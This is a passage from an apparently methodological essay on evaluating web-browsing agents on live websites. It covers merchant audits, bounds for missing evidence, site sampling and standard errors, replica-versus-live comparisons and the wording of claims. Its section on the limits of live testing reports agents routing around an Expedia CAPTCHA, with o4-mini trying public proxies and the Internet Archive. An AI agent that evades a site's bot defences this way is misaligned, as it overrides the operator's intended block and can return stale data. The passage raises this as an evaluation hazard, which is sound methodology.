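All these benchmarks fix the tasks and compare agents. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues instead fix the shopping instruction and the method of visiting sites, and compare merchants. They ask whether a site lets an automated visitor in, whether its pages contain enough information to decide on the purchase, and whether anything would later prove what terms the agent saw.

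Their pilot includes a resort whose page listed a nightly rate and a mandatory charge but not the tax. An agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether the stay was affordable. A benchmark that counts only a booking as success would record the agent's refusal to guess as a failure. In this case the agent could still reject the resort, because its cancellation rule was clear and did not meet the buyer's condition.

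Such gaps seem common. In a rule-based survey of 330 online shops, a simple automated client could work out the full price at only 18. The true number may be higher, because an audit confirmed only 62% of a sample of the survey's verdicts on prices and terms, and the errors mostly understated what the shops had published. Even so, a task writer should check that a site contains the information the task needs.

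Access also depends on the kind of visitor. In the detailed assessments of four merchants, three refused clients that identified themselves as automated. All three admitted an AI assistant working in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step. The two kinds of visit differed in several ways, so this does not prove that clients were refused because they identified themselves as automated. But an access rate applies only to the kind of visitor it was measured with.

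The study's treatment of missing evidence is worth copying. Let *C* be the share of checks with a known result, weighted by importance, and *L* the share that the merchant passed, weighted the same way. The observed score is 100*L*/*C*. The true score must lie between 100*L*, if every unknown check would fail, and 100(*L* + 1 − *C*), if every one would pass. Two merchants scored 50.0, but *C* was 0.15 for one and 0.90 for the other, so the first merchant's true score could lie anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 and the second's from 45 to 55.

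The same calculation works for web agents, with tasks in place of checks. It keeps blocked or unjudged tasks visible, whereas a simple average would drop them or count them as failures.

| Source | What it controls | What it gives up | Evidence about live performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | site data, dates, faults | logins, bot defences, real data | mixed, from three agents |
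| *WebArena-Pro* | application version and data, reset for each task | the public web | none from paired live tasks |
| *WebForge* | page content, difficulty, interruptions | servers, other users, full-sized sites | same order of three models |
| *WebRetriever* | starting page, use of search engines | exact repetition | direct, for the tasks it includes |
| Anupam and colleagues | harness, pairing of models | success rates, exact repetition | direct, but only as preferences |
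| Ye and colleagues | screenshots and instructions | acting on the site, correction by the user | none beyond single recorded steps |
| de Valois-Franklin and colleagues | instruction and type of visitor | comparison of agents | direct, for access and published terms |

### A procedure for combining the designs

Suppose a company wants to know how well an agent would handle the requests its staff send to suppliers' websites. The steps below use the controlled designs where they work well, but base the final claim on a sample from the live websites.

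1. Write the claim first. It names the agent, the harness, the requests, the sites and the period, and it says whether a site that refuses the agent counts as a failure.
2. List the sites and tasks that the claim covers. Here the list comes from last quarter's purchasing records. Requests stay on it even if they look difficult.
3. Sample sites before tasks, then sample tasks within each chosen site.
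4. Run a toy benchmark, only to catch harness faults.
5. Test on replicas, especially tasks that would change something on the real site.
6. Confirm the result on the live sample.
7. Repeat some or all of the runs on different days.
8. Report everything left out, with reasons and numbers.

The third step prevents a few busy or convenient sites from supplying most of the tasks. One good method is to select sites with probability proportional to their number of requests, then draw three requests from each chosen site. A site with 30 requests is ten times as likely to be chosen as a site with three, but each of its requests is then a tenth as likely to be drawn. These effects cancel, so every request has the same overall chance of selection and a plain average of the results estimates the success rate. The company would have to include its very largest suppliers automatically, group the smallest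 ones, and weight the results to match.

About two dozen MiniWoB++ pages are enough for the fourth step, with at least one for each action the agent may need. If the agent cannot drag, scroll or pick a date on an empty page, the evaluator checks the action log and fixes the harness. The evaluator leaves the MiniWoB++ score out of the claim about real websites.

### How many sites to test

An evaluator with 300 tasks can cover many sites with a few tasks each, or fewer sites with more tasks each. The table compares these options using the design effect introduced earlier, assuming a correlation ρ of 0.1 between tasks on the same site and a success rate of 50%.

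| Sites | Tasks per site | Effective sample | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 77 | 5.7 points |
| 30 | 10 | 158 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 3 | 250 | 3.2 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 2.9 points |

For 100 sites with three tasks each, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. The effective sample is 300 / 1.2 = 250, and the standard error is √(0.25 / 250), or about 3.2 points. A 95% interval would extend about six points either way. Using 300 sites with one task each would be slightly more precise, but each site may need an account and some preparation, and that design gives no way to estimate ρ.

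Repeating runs adds less precision than testing on more sites. If a fifth of the variance in outcomes comes from chance differences between runs of the same task, running every task three times would lower the standard error only from 3.2 to about 3.0 points. With the same effort, testing 300 sites with three tasks each would lower it to 1.8 points.

Repeated runs show whether the agent is reliable. An average success rate of 60% could mean that it always completes the same 60% of requests, or that it completes any request six times out of ten. A company can work around the first agent's failures by giving it only the requests it can do, but this won't work with the second. Repeating runs on different days also catches changes to the sites. When de Valois-Franklin and colleagues revisited their 330 shops a day later, access to the product page had changed at 13 of them.

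### Linking replica results to live results

Replicas are most useful when some tasks run on both the replica and the original. Suppose the company has copies of some suppliers' sites and runs 60 harmless tasks in both places:

| | Live success | Live failure |
|---|---|---|
| Replica success | 36 | 9 |
| Replica failure | 3 | 12 |

The agent completes 45 tasks on the replicas (75%) and 39 on the live sites (65%), a drop of ten points. Only the 12 tasks whose outcomes differ between replica and live site contribute to this estimate. Its standard error is √(12 − 6²/60) / 60, or about 5.6 points, even before allowing for clustering. The true drop could plausibly be close to zero or about 20 points, so the company would need more pairs before using the estimate as a correction.

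With enough pairs, the company could estimate the agent's live success rate for orders, which it tested only on replicas, by subtracting the drop it measured on harmless tasks. This assumes that moving to the live site lowers the success rate equally for both kinds of task. The drop may be larger for orders, since checkouts often have stricter defences than product pages. The company should report this assumption alongside the estimate.

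### Reporting refusals and wording the claim

Suppose that 16 of the 100 sites in the live test refused the agent, blocking 48 tasks. On the other 84 sites, the agent completed 168 tasks and failed 72. The remaining 12 tasks had no clear verdict because the raters could not agree or the site went down.

| What the figure describes | Unclear tasks count as failures | Unclear tasks count as successes |
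|---|---|---|
| All 300 requests, with refusals as failures | 56% | 60% |
| The 252 requests on sites that admitted the agent | 67% | 71% |

A developer could also leave out the 12 unclear tasks and report 168 out of 240, or 70%. All of these figures are calculated correctly, but they measure different things.

Refusals also make the first figure less precise than planned, because all three tasks fail on a site that blocks the agent. If ρ is 0.1 among the sites that allow the agent, it is about 0.32 across all 100 sites. This reduces the effective sample size from 250 to about 183 and raises the standard error to 3.7 points.

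A weak wording of the result would be:

> "Our agent achieves 70% on real websites, which shows that it is ready to handle purchasing."

This sentence leaves out the refused sites and the unclear tasks, does not say whose requests they were, and moves from a success rate to a judgement about readiness. A sound wording would be:

> "In November 2026 the agent attempted 300 requests, with a limit of 40 steps each. We drew them at random from the requests our staff sent to suppliers' websites last quarter, excluding those that place an order. The agent completed 56% (95% interval 49% to 63%). Sixteen of the 100 sites blocked it, and we count their 48 requests as failures. On the other 84 sites, it completed 67%. Two people judged each run. Twelve requests had no clear verdict, and we count them as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the figures to 60% and 71%."

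The full write-up should add the model and harness versions, how the agent identified itself, and the results on replicas. The longer wording makes a narrower claim, but it lets a reader at another company judge how much their own suppliers and requests differ from those tested.

### Limits of live testing

Bot defences limit what a live test can measure, and an agent may respond to them in ways the evaluator does not want. Anupam and colleagues gave agents 220 tasks on Expedia, which reliably showed their system a CAPTCHA. Depending on the model, agents searched Google, switched to another travel site or opened a new tab. The o4-mini agent also tried public proxies and the Internet Archive. An archived page can supply an out-of-date price, and a proxy may bypass a block that the site's operator intended. The evaluator should decide beforehand which of these routes are allowed, and check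 the logs before counting a run as a success.

Testing can change how a site responds, as the growing number of blocks during WebGym training showed. If an evaluator runs all of one agent's tasks before another's, the second agent may face stricter defences. Mixing the agents' runs in random order spreads this effect between them.

Testing on real websites also raises questions about site terms and the law. A robots.txt file lists the pages automated visitors should avoid, but following it is not the same as having permission. According to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, a US federal appeals court in August 2026 lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. That dispute centred on the developer's choice not to announce the agent, and the general legal position remains unsettled. Asking the site's owner for permission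 is the safest course, but it may bias the sample, because owners who agree may run friendlier sites than those who refuse. Sites whose owners refuse therefore belong in the list of exclusions.

Purchases are the hardest case, and their lasting effects can start well before payment. Adding an item to a basket can reserve scarce stock, and filling in a form can create a customer record or send someone a message. The merchant study therefore recorded the addresses of basket, booking and login pages without opening them. ClawBench blocks only the final request, which lets a test go further.

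Unlike a public benchmark, a company can have the agent prepare real orders that its staff need anyway, so nobody has to cancel them. A person checks each order before it goes out. This tests the agent and the checker together, so the company should also record how often the checker had to correct something.
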